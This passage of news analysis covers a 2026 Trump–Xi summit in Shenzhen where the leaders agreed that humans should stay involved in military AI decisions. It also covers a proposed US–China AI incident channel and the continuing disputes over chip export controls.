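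Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and give each side a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

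It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent had presented the summit as a chance to advance the dialogue, but no report of a formal session was found.

The agreement on military decisions could reduce the danger of automated war, because a person would have a chance to catch a false alarm before a counterattack if both sides kept to it. But the public accounts don't define "involved", so an officer with 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might count. The agreement also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

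The US and China were still competing over the hardware needed to build advanced AI. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that easier agreements can build trust. An incident channel fits that approach because each side can warn the other of a runaway system without revealing how advanced its own models are, a disclosure that a joint slowdown would require.
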